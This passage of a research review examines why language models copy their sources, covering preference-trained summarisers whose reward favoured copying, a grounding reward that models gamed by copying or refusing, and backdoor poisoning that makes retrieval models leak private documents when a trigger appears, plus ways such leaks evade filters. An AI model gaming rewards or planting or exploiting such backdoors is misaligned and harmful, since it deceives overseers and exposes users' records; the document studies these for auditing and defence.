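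Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where *ρ* is the original model and *π* the one in training. The second term penalises summaries that have become more probable than they were originally, which limits how far the model drifts. In a test on story-writing without this penalty, GPT-2 produced strings of disconnected words that the reward model liked.

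A model trained with this penalty can still copy heavily. The ideal model under this objective multiplies each summary's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. For news articles *β* was 0.1, and the researchers scaled the scores so that the original model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1. If 1% of those summaries are copies, and copies score half a point higher than the rest, their probability grows by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, relative to the other summaries. This raises the share of copies to 60%. If copies score a full point higher, the share is 99.6%. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model that fits its data perfectly copies as often as the reference summaries do, but under this objective a modest preference for copies can lead to almost constant copying. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but it moves the model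 in the same direction.

### Copying, accuracy and the raters' verdict

The main models were trained on 60,000 human choices per dataset. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports the share of summary sentences that don't occur in the source, and the copying rates below are 100% minus that share. The last two columns show how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged to contain only statements that the source supports.

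| Model | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/DailyMail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned on reference summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on human choices | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on references, then trained on choices | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Human references | 1% | 3% | – | – |

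These are exact matches of whole sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so closer paraphrasing can't explain the rise. Beam search can't explain it either, because the researchers sampled from every model, with the same settings for each dataset. The difference in copying again hardly showed in the ROUGE scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the model trained only on choices scored 37.4 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.5 for the one fine-tuned on references.

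The accuracy check is small, but the gap between 26 and 11 is too large to dismiss. Training on choices improved accuracy only slightly unless it also led to heavy copying. The model first trained on references rose from 8 to 11 on one dataset and from 19 to 20 on the other. The models that copied less often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

Raters chose the copying model's summaries over the human references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They chose them over summaries from the model whose training began with those references for 80% of posts and 74% of articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the copying model's summaries for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

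The copying model varied where it copied from. Its summary began with the source's first three words for 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles. These rates fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay" and 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:". The model may not have learned this from the raters, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, and Ziegler and colleagues accept that their reward model may have learned little beyond rewarding copying.

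### Two explanations

Under the raters' written instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the source or, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word. The instructions didn't mention copying.

Ziegler and colleagues first suggest that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, its copies were accurate, and so the ratings reinforced them. This can happen even if raters are careful and don't care about copying at all. Suppose a rater sees one accurate copy and three paraphrases, each with a 20% chance of being accurate, and picks at random among the accurate summaries. The rater will choose the copy with probability

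$$\frac{1-0.8^4}{4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.74$$

compared with 0.25 if accuracy made no difference. If each paraphrase has a 63% chance of being accurate, like the summaries of the model fine-tuned on news references, the figure drops to 0.39. That may be why training on choices made this model copy less than plain GPT-2. It doesn't work for the Reddit posts, where the model fine-tuned on references was nearly as inaccurate as plain GPT-2 and copied about as rarely, yet ended at 6% instead of 71%. The researchers mention considerable variation between training runs, but a gap that wide probably has another cause.

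Accuracy also doesn't explain why raters preferred copies to human references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that raters wanted to work quickly and could check for copied text very fast. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

Raters may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. When choosing one of four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 46% and 38% could be due to chance.

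Quality control could have made a shortcut shared by the raters harder to notice. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, tested freelancers on comparisons where several trusted raters had agreed, and removed those who did badly. If the trusted raters favoured copies, this test would have kept freelancers who did too. The system also needed answers within about 30 minutes, so bad ratings could enter training before anyone spotted them.

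A later experiment helps to distinguish the raters' shortcuts from their real preferences. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters much more closely. The raters still preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article to its reference summary, and when the researchers checked, they generally agreed. On Reddit posts, however, simple extractive baselines did poorly, whereas in 2019 the first three sentences had beaten the references 97% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the later experiment used a filtered set of posts and shorter summaries. But it suggests that the preference for copied news was partly reasonable, and that the preference for copied Reddit posts came mostly from how the first raters worked.

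People may also judge summaries by different standards from those they follow when writing them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), one annotator wrote abstractive summaries, with a density of 2.5, but preferred the much more extractive summaries of a language model, Instruct Davinci, 57% of the time. This result comes from only one person, and 57% is not far from an even split.

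### Why honest ratings can have the effect of altered data

Ziegler and colleagues' raters mostly seem to have followed their instructions, but the instructions left out something the researchers cared about. A rater who picks a summary because it is accurate provides the same data as one who picks it because it is copied, so the reward model can't distinguish the two reasons. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody intended to reward.

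An omission of this kind can also affect every comparison in the dataset, whereas at least half of the training examples in the poisoning experiments were clean. The shift in GPT-2 is better established than the one in those experiments because the researchers counted GPT-2's exact copies, but the sizes of the two shifts can't be compared directly because they were measured differently.

Filtering the data wouldn't help much, because an ordinary copied sentence would usually pass all four of the checks that Thota and Nilizadeh used to find poisoned summaries. Each choice in favour of a copy is also defensible by itself, but researchers can detect a pattern by measuring how often raters pick the more extractive summary. Since human ratings can also lead a model to copy, a sudden rise in copying doesn't prove that someone has attacked the model.

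### Changes to preference training since 2019

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the ratings. They sent raters large batches and retrained between them, rather than collecting choices continuously during training. This left time for checks. They defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can't read it. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per summary, and answered their questions in a shared chat room and on video calls. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

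Copying no longer took over in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. After preference training, the overlap in word pairs between summaries and posts rose slightly for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and fell slightly for one with 6.7 billion. Better ratings may not be the only reason, since both models had first been fine-tuned on reference summaries, and in 2019 models trained only that way copied far less. The raters were now biased towards longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's win rate against the reference summaries from 70% to 65%.

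More recent systems often replace human raters with a program. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They then trained Llama 3 8B to favour high-scoring summaries over low-scoring ones using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. An automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.86 to 0.93, and abstractiveness barely fell, from 0.696 to 0.691. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best-scoring summaries lowered abstractiveness to 0.588, and fine-tuning on human references lowered it to 0.516. Song and colleagues attribute these larger drops to ordinary fine-tuning using only one summary of each document.

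The same method can increase copying if the preferred summaries are more extractive. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024), the preferred summary always came from beam search and the rejected one from random sampling. Training ran for three rounds, with the updated model generating new beam-search summaries each time. The output became more faithful but also more extractive, often copying whole sentences. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the first beam-search summaries, which were already slightly extractive.

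The clearest recent parallel comes from long answers to questions based on retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker considers supported. If a share *q* of the sentences are copies, *s*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of copies that are supported and *s*<sub>*a*</sub> is the same share for sentences in the model's own words, the reward is

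$$s_a + q\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, 98.1% of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8% of the others. A model could therefore raise its reward by up to ten points by copying more, without getting better at writing accurate sentences.

Similarly, the share of copied words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers rose from 39% to 73% during training, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A penalty for drifting from the original model held copying at 39%, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. A direct penalty on copying cut it to 12%, but the model then declined to answer 65% of the questions.

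Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward that credits a sentence only if it is supported, the model wrote it itself, and it says more than the question does. Training with this reward increased the number of supported sentences the model wrote itself in all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. The median increase was 46%, and copying and refusals did not rise markedly.

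## Models trained to copy on purpose

Copying was unintended in most of the earlier cases, but two groups of researchers have made it the goal, one to get more reliable answers and the other to show how an attacker could steal documents. Both worked on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. As in summarisation, the model can either quote or reword its source text.

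### Building a preference for quotation

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from contradicting the documents they are given. They compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more invented less. Six models is a small sample, but the pattern led them to train a model, CopyPasteLLM, to prefer answers that copy from the documents.

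They began with six candidate answers to each question, all written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. One came from the question alone, without any documents. Two were ordinary answers based on the documents, one of them with citations. The other three copied to different degrees:

- The strictest candidate consists of relevant sentences from the documents, unchanged but in a new order.
- The linked candidate adds connecting sentences of up to 15 words.
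- The refined candidate is free text that the model revises up to five times, following criticism from a second prompt, until a score based on coverage and density reaches 0.99.

Even the refined candidate must be highly extractive to reach that target. Under the scoring formula, at least 98% of its words must lie in copied spans, and its density must be about 6 or more.

The table gives averages over three datasets for the candidates based on documents. Faithfulness combines two automatic scores. Perplexity measures how poorly the small model GPT-2 predicts the text. Long and colleagues treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text.

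| Candidate | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences only | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Copied sentences with links | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Refined | 88.9 | 26.1 |

The copying candidates score high on faithfulness partly because automatic scores of this kind tend to rise with coverage. The linking sentences lower the score by ten points, probably because the documents don't support them.

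Next, a program filtered the candidates for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency. Another language model compared those that passed in pairs, checking for altered facts and false connections, and the results gave each candidate an Elo-style rating, as in chess. For the 349 questions with known answers, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the best copying candidate, which became the preferred response. They added wrong answers to the other copying candidates and used these, along with the ordinary candidates, as the rejected responses.

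They describe the result as 365 training samples, but each question produced about five pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so the model trained on roughly 1,800 pairs.

### The loss that teaches the preference

CopyPasteLLM learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this method from the same objective that Ziegler and colleagues used to train GPT-2 on human choices. Since the ideal model under that objective scales each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, its own probabilities reveal the reward:

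$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

Here *x* is the question with its documents, *y* an answer, *π* the model in training, *ρ* the original model and *β* the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. *C*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another is *σ* of the difference between their rewards, where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). For a preferred answer *y*<sub>*w*</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>*l*</sub>, this gives the loss

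$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, *π* and *ρ* are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Long and colleagues set *β* to 0.3, so the loss falls to 0.22 if training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

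The only reason the model learns to copy is that the preferred answers copy more than the rejected ones. When both answers in a pair copy, the model mainly learns to end with the correct answer.

### More copying, and higher accuracy

Long and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in sizes of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on FaithEval, where the documents contradict common knowledge and the right answer is the one in the documents. The trained models scored between 89% and 93%, while the best rival methods scored between 68% and 80%.

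This comparison favours CopyPasteLLM, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from other parts of FaithEval. On ConFiQA, a similar dataset not used in its training, the Llama 3 version scored 81–87%. That was five to nine points higher than the best of the other methods not trained on ConFiQA, but a method that was trained on it scored 88–92%.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of copying, because the models had to answer with a single letter. When the Llama 3 version wrote full answers on FaithEval, 37% contained the exact reference answer, compared with 34% for the original model when it was told to rely on the documents. The other two models improved by nine or ten points. Long and colleagues note that exact matches are hard to achieve because the reference answers are long.

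Two direct measures of copying rose for Llama 3. Median coverage went from 55% to 84% and median density from 2.7 to 10.5, even though the median answer shrank from 199 tokens to 126. The density scores had a standard deviation of 15.5, so some answers must have copied much longer passages. But copying more is not enough by itself to make answers accurate. A rival method that steers decoding towards the documents had a median density of 50 but an accuracy of only 69% on FaithEval.

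An experiment with Llama 3.1 suggests that the correct answers added to the training examples were essential. Without them, accuracy often fell close to the original model's. Part of this drop may be due to format, since the model sometimes mentioned the right answer but didn't select it. Removing the copying candidates from training also lowered accuracy, so copying seems to have helped too.

Copying helped most when the documents contained a clear answer. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 75% to 87% on medical questions that experts easily agreed on. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and Llama 3.1's fell slightly.

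It is unclear whether the trained models write less fluently, because the perplexity scores cover only the candidate answers. The passages CopyPasteLLM copied were about as relevant to the question as those copied by other methods, or more so. But that comparison covers only the copied passages, so it could miss a loss of relevance in the rest of the answer.

### A backdoor that reproduces documents

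Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, trained models to reproduce the fetched documents only when a question contains a secret trigger. This could expose private material, since a person allowed to ask a medical assistant questions may not be allowed to read the records it draws on. The paper assumes an attacker who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data but can't alter the documents or the program that fetches them. The researchers tested one version of the attack that repeats documents word for word and another that paraphrases them.

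With 3% of the training data poisoned, the word-for-word attack succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 2 and 76% on Vicuna, averaged over four medical datasets. In a 2025 revision with newer models and 5% of the training data poisoned, the averages were 82% for Llama 3.1, 97% for Qwen2.5 and 94% for a small Gemma model. The paraphrasing attack succeeded 69% of the time on Llama 2 and 64% on Gemma.

The revision also varied the amount of poison for Llama 3.1 on one dataset:

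| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the word-for-word attack | – | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 52.8% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 56.6% | 55.6% |

The backdoor has no visible effect on accuracy. But the test uses multiple-choice questions, so it wouldn't show whether the model also copied more in ordinary written answers.

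The copying may have spread beyond the trigger. Peng and colleagues asked Gemma outright to repeat its documents, without using the trigger. On one dataset, three such requests succeeded at most 1% of the time before the poisoning and 16–19% of the time afterwards. The researchers suggest that the poisoning strengthened a general tendency to repeat the supplied text. However, these were explicit requests to copy, so the results don't show that the model also copied when asked ordinary questions.

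### Leaks without copied spans

Peng and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma. Instructing the model not to repeat the documents barely helped, lowering the success rate of the word-for-word attack from 97% to 95% and that of the paraphrasing attack from 65% to 63%. A filter that blocked outputs too similar to the documents cut the word-for-word attack's success rate to zero, but the paraphrasing attack's only to 43%.

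The zero follows from how Peng and colleagues defined success. They counted a word-for-word attack as successful if the output shared more than 95% of a document's entities, such as names and technical terms, and the filter blocked all outputs above that threshold. An output with 94% of the entities would pass the filter and count as a failed attack, although it might reveal nearly everything.

A detector that looks for copied spans would have even more trouble with paraphrases. Suppose the council's decision to approve the new bridge was confidential. The earlier paraphrase, "After lengthy discussion, councillors backed plans for a crossing", reveals the decision without copying two words in a row. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag almost every harmless answer.

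Measuring similarity of meaning doesn't solve the problem either, because a legitimate answer also draws its meaning from the documents, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*. They propose inserting meaningless marker strings into the fetched text and blocking any output that contains one. A paraphrase would probably omit the markers, so they also give a second copy of the model a modified version of the question that requires it to output a marker. If the copy doesn't, something in the question may be overriding its instructions. They designed this for attacks that rely on cleverly worded questions, but it might also catch a backdoor, because the trigger could make the second copy paraphrase the documents instead of outputting the marker.

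### Auditing for constant and triggered copying

If a model copies on every input, an auditor can detect it with almost any set of documents. CopyPasteLLM's scores varied widely, but its density was so far above the original model's that about a hundred ordinary questions should reveal the difference. The same kind of test would suit the poisoned summarisers in Thota and Nilizadeh's experiments, which also needed no trigger.

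Triggered copying is much harder to find. If the trigger occurs in one input in 100,000, a test of 2,000 ordinary documents has only a 2% chance of including it. Even if one output in the test had a density of 100, it would raise the average by 0.05. The auditor therefore has to inspect the most extractive outputs individually and keep monitoring the model while it is in use.

Access to the training data would help an auditor more. To teach word-for-word copying, an attacker needs training targets that reproduce their inputs, and the auditor can find these by measuring the density of each target. Paraphrased targets have a lower density, but in a question-answering dataset they look odd because they restate documents instead of answering the question. In a summarisation dataset they would not look odd, because every reference summary restates its document.

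An auditor without the training data could ask the model to repeat its documents and compare the results with a clean version's. Peng and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that this might expose a backdoor even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The comparison is necessary because some clean models also comply with such requests. Llama 3.1 did so between 9% and 73% of the time, depending on the request and dataset.

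### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself to see what it learns is another obvious precaution, but it can give a false sense of safety. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with almost no effect alone can create a backdoor when a developer mixes them with clean ones.

In their main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared,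 and never otherwise. Training longer on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

This seems to happen because the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could explain the German. The model tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent but absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists involve the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

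Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where *n*<sub>*p*</sub> and *n*<sub>*c*</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With unrelated clean data, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

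The experiments broadly fit this account. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the names. The effect also appeared in an image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 10% of patched pictures of other digits for a 7. This rose to 61% when the training data also included 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4.

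Clarke and colleagues didn't test copying, and their language experiments used two fairly small models. But the retrieval backdoor's training data had a similar structure, with a few triggered examples among many ordinary questions. The clean examples may have played a different role there, because Peng and colleagues tested the model on the same task they had poisoned. In the image experiment, the model almost always classified patched pictures of the digits 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean data. A model trained only on the copying examples might likewise learn to copy every time, and the clean questions would then teach it when not to copy.

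In either case, the auditor needs to test a model trained on the complete mixture, and the test will find the backdoor only if its inputs include the trigger or something close to it.

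## Why unrelated poison might produce copying

In most of the other cases, the cause of copying is fairly easy to identify. The translation data contained copied sentences, many CNN/DailyMail references lift phrases from the article, and the 2019 raters often chose summaries that copied. The poisoned summaries from 2024 and 2026 had no obvious feature that would encourage copying, and nobody appears to have tested why models trained on them scored as more extractive.

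There are at least five possible explanations:

- The models write source sentences with a word or two changed, and the sentence-similarity score counts these as copies.
- The language models that rewrote the training summaries brought them closer to the source.
- The altered summaries contradict the clean ones. This makes paraphrasing less certain, so the decoder falls back on copying.
- The poison strengthens lead bias, and the models copy the opening of the source.
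- Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes models copy more, with or without poison.

More than one of these explanations could be true. The hardest result to explain is that the altered-facts poison raised the score more than inverted sentiment did, even though it changes one detail and leaves the rest of the summary almost intact. An explanation that works only for inverted sentiment is therefore incomplete.

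### Edited sentences that score as copies

If the problem lies in the score, the score should rise while density stays flat or falls, because changing a single word breaks a copied span. This explanation fits the inverted summaries well, since the 2024 output about stolen books reads like a list of source sentences with "not" inserted.

An embedding can overlook an edit only if the rest of the sentence already matches the source. Suppose a clean model paraphrases a source sentence with a similarity of 0.70, and a poisoned model writes the same paraphrase with a wrong date. The similarity will stay at about 0.70 or fall slightly. For it to reach 0.85, the poisoned model must also use wording closer to the source, and the embedding's tendency to overlook edits doesn't explain why it would.

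The altered-facts poison should not have this effect, because a model that imitated those summaries perfectly would keep its old score. Misread edits also cannot explain the 2024 output in which nine of ten sentences were exact copies. This explanation may account for part of the reported rise, especially with inverted sentiment, but something else must have brought the models closer to their sources.

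### Rewritten summaries that stay closer to the source

A language model that rewrites a summary could make it more like the source, for example by replacing a journalist's unusual phrase with a plainer one that appears in the article. Anyone with the training data could test this without training a model, by comparing the density of the summaries before and after rewriting. Thota and Nilizadeh don't report such a comparison.

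The rewriting changed more than the sentiment. In Thota and Nilizadeh's printed example about job figures, GPT-3.5 also changed "mostly due to" to "primarily attributed to", which does not affect whether the news is good. But GPT-3.5 wrote only the inverted summaries of 2024. GPT-2 wrote the toxic ones, and in the printed example it kept the first two sentences, dropped the other two and added abuse. GPT-5-mini wrote the altered facts and the bias of 2026. It would be odd if three such different models had all moved the summaries closer to sources they may never have seen.

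The explanation almost certainly fails for altered facts. Changing a word inside a copied span breaks the span, and changing a word elsewhere leaves the density the same. Unless the new word happens to match the source, the altered summary can't be more extractive than the original.

The amounts don't fit either. Suppose the clean summaries have a similarity score of 0.70, and an attacker replaces 10% of them with complete copies of source sentences, which score 1. The average for the training set is then

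$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.73$$

The poisoned models scored between 0.77 and 0.90. If the models imitated their training data in proportion, even openly extractive poison would not produce scores this high. Decoding can amplify a small amount of copying in the training data, as it did in translation, but the altered-facts poison added no copying.

### Contradictory summaries and uncertain paraphrasing

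Suppose a tenth of the training summaries reverse the sentiment of their sources. When the model describes a fall in unemployment, its training now supports both "dropped" and "increased". This splits the probability that one good paraphrase used to have, so a copied sentence may become the most likely choice. If so, entropy should be higher where the model begins a paraphrase, and copying should increase more under beam search than under sampling. Thota and Nilizadeh don't say which decoding method they used.

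Models tended to be more certain when they copied. Xu and colleagues examined 10,000 token choices by each of their models and checked whether the resulting word pair occurred in the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 for pairs from the article and 2.27 for new ones, equivalent to choosing among about 2.6 and 9.7 equally likely tokens. On XSum the gap was smaller, with medians of 1.20 and 1.75. The models trained on XSum, which has more abstractive references, were thus more certain of their new wording than those trained on CNN/DailyMail.

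The pointer-generator network gives more direct evidence, because its switch shows when it copies. Wilber and colleagues found that the switch's weight on generating fell as the entropy of the vocabulary distribution rose, with correlations of −0.47 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.55 on XSum, so the network tended to copy when it was unsure which word to generate. But part of speech alone explained 59% of the variation in the switch on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 27% for the entropies of the vocabulary and copy distributions.

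Both findings are correlations, and low entropy may be a result of copying rather than its cause, because the next word is easy to predict once a model has begun to copy a sentence. Neither study changed the model's uncertainty to test whether copying followed.

Unpredictable training targets don't seem to cause copying in other settings. Many of XSum's references contain unsupported details that no model could reliably predict, yet models fine-tuned on XSum copy very little. When Khayrallah and Koehn added as many mismatched translations as good ones, quality fell only slightly, whereas widespread copying would have ruined it. Neither case matches this one exactly, since XSum's references are also highly abstractive and the translation system had no pretrained habit of copying.

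The argument also depends on the poison affecting only paraphrases. When a reference copies the word "dropped" from the article, the inverted version replaces that word too. Suppose a paraphrase has a probability of 0.40 and a copied sentence 0.38. If the poison lowers both by a tenth, they fall to 0.36 and 0.34, and the paraphrase is still more likely. If it lowers only the paraphrase, the copied sentence becomes more likely, at 0.38 to 0.36.

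Altered facts fit this explanation worst. If each summary contains five facts and the poison changes one of them in 10% of summaries, any given fact is wrong 2% of the time. If the wrong values are spread evenly over 50 alternatives, the entropy at that word rises by at most 0.18, which is small compared with the gap of 1.32 between copied and new word pairs on CNN/DailyMail. The affected words are also names, dates and numbers, which a good summary copies anyway, so a wrong value in the reference discourages copying the right one.

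Yoshida describes similar noise. If every sentence has a small chance of containing a typo, a typical long text contains several, but the most likely text contains none. Similarly, the correct fact remains by far the most likely one when 2% of its occurrences are wrong. A decoder that searches for likely outputs should therefore rarely reproduce these errors, and the poison should not stop it from paraphrasing the text around the fact.

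Contradictory examples might instead weaken everything a model learns in fine-tuning, leaving it closer to its pretrained behaviour. For BART and PEGASUS, that would mean more copying. But recent decoder-only models tend to paraphrase without fine-tuning, so this would not easily explain why the decoder-only models in the 2026 experiment also shifted towards copying.

### The attention heads that copy

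Research on the inside of transformers shows how copying works and suggests another way in which poison could increase it. An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from one token's position to another's. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence. These work in pairs:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. In the bridge passage, the position of "bridge" now holds the information that "Street" precedes it.
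2. When the model has just written "Street", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a position marked as following "Street". It finds "bridge" and raises that word's probability.

If the model then writes "bridge", the same steps lead it to write "to" and then "lorries". The rule works for any sequence, including one that never occurred in training. This helps to explain why a model that has copied a few words tends to continue.

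Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small models but mostly correlations for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Switching off their induction heads reduced their predictions of artificial token sequences to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. But induction heads are not the only components involved. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the feed-forward block from the layer with the strongest induction head did about as much damage as removing the head, or more.

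All of these are decoder-only models, but BART and PEGASUS may copy in a similar way. Xu and colleagues found that when the models' entropy was low, their attention focused on source tokens that matched the word just generated and the next word. The models seemed to locate the current position in the article and copy the word that followed.

Paraphrasing relies partly on different heads from copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept heads, which carry the meaning of whole words. Switching off the concept heads damaged translation and synonym choice far more than it damaged literal copying. Poison could therefore increase copying by damaging the concept heads, without strengthening the token heads.

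The concept heads may be easier to damage. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), removing a small set of them caused large drops in accuracy. Literal copying seems to be spread across more heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a pruning study in which copying ability declined almost steadily as heads were removed, which suggests that nearly all of them contributed.

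This idea is speculative, because nobody appears to have examined the attention heads of a poisoned summariser. It also doesn't explain why putting a wrong date in a tenth of the summaries would damage a model's ability to choose synonyms, when the rest of each summary still trains that ability.

### Many possible copies, and stronger lead bias

The argument from translation relies on each sentence having only one exact copy, but a summary can copy many different sets of sentences. There are 4,060 ways to copy three sentences from a 30-sentence article in their original order.

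Yoshida and colleagues' formula covers this case. If a share *e* of the training summaries are copies, spread evenly over *M* sets, one of these sets becomes the most likely output once there are more than *M*(1 − *e*)/*e* equally good paraphrased summaries.

If *e* is 10% and there is only one possible copy, there would need to be more than nine good paraphrases. With 4,060 possible copies, there would need to be more than 36,540. A summary of several sentences could still have that many, because 16 independent choices between two equally good wordings give 65,536 versions.

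Lead bias makes a copied summary much more likely to be the model's most likely output. If copying has a total probability of 10% and half of copied summaries consist of the first three sentences, that summary has a probability of 5%, about 2,000 times what it would be if all copied summaries were equally likely. It becomes the most likely output once there are more than 18 equally likely paraphrases.

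The translation argument therefore carries over fairly well as a reason why clean summarisers copy more than their references do, but it explains much less about the effect of poison, which adds no copies. If the poison alters a tenth of the paraphrased summaries and none of the copied ones, the threshold falls from 36,540 to 32,886. The poison reduces the probability of each paraphrase by only a tenth, whereas one more choice between two equally good wordings would halve it. This reduction could switch summaries already close to the threshold from paraphrasing to copying, but it is unlikely to raise the average score from 0.70 to 0.85.

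A stronger lead bias could have a far larger effect because it can multiply the probability of one particular copy. It is also the closest thing to an explanation that Thota and Nilizadeh offer. Their 2026 paper contrasts poisoned models with clean ones that spread their attention over the whole document, but it reports no measurements of attention.

If they are right, most of the copied text should come from the first few sentences of the source. Thota and Nilizadeh could easily check this by recording the position of the closest source sentence for each summary sentence, which their similarity score already identifies.

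The evidence is mixed. Poisoned models were almost as sensitive to tampering elsewhere in a document as to tampering with its opening. The copied summary printed in 2024 begins with the first two sentences of its source but also includes the last. In that experiment, unpoisoned BART already included the opening sentences in most of its summaries, which left less room for an increase.

Lead bias could also rise without more copying. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes copying as two processes, selecting a source and transferring its content, and lead bias concerns only the selection. The altered-facts poison keeps the order of the documents and mostly keeps the order of the summary's content, so it's unclear why training on it would make a model favour the opening.

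### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model copy. In work by Goyal and colleagues, a version of BART that had learned to paraphrase began to copy soon after training on clean CNN/DailyMail data. If small datasets have this effect in general, the content of the poison doesn't matter, and the altered-facts result is no longer puzzling.

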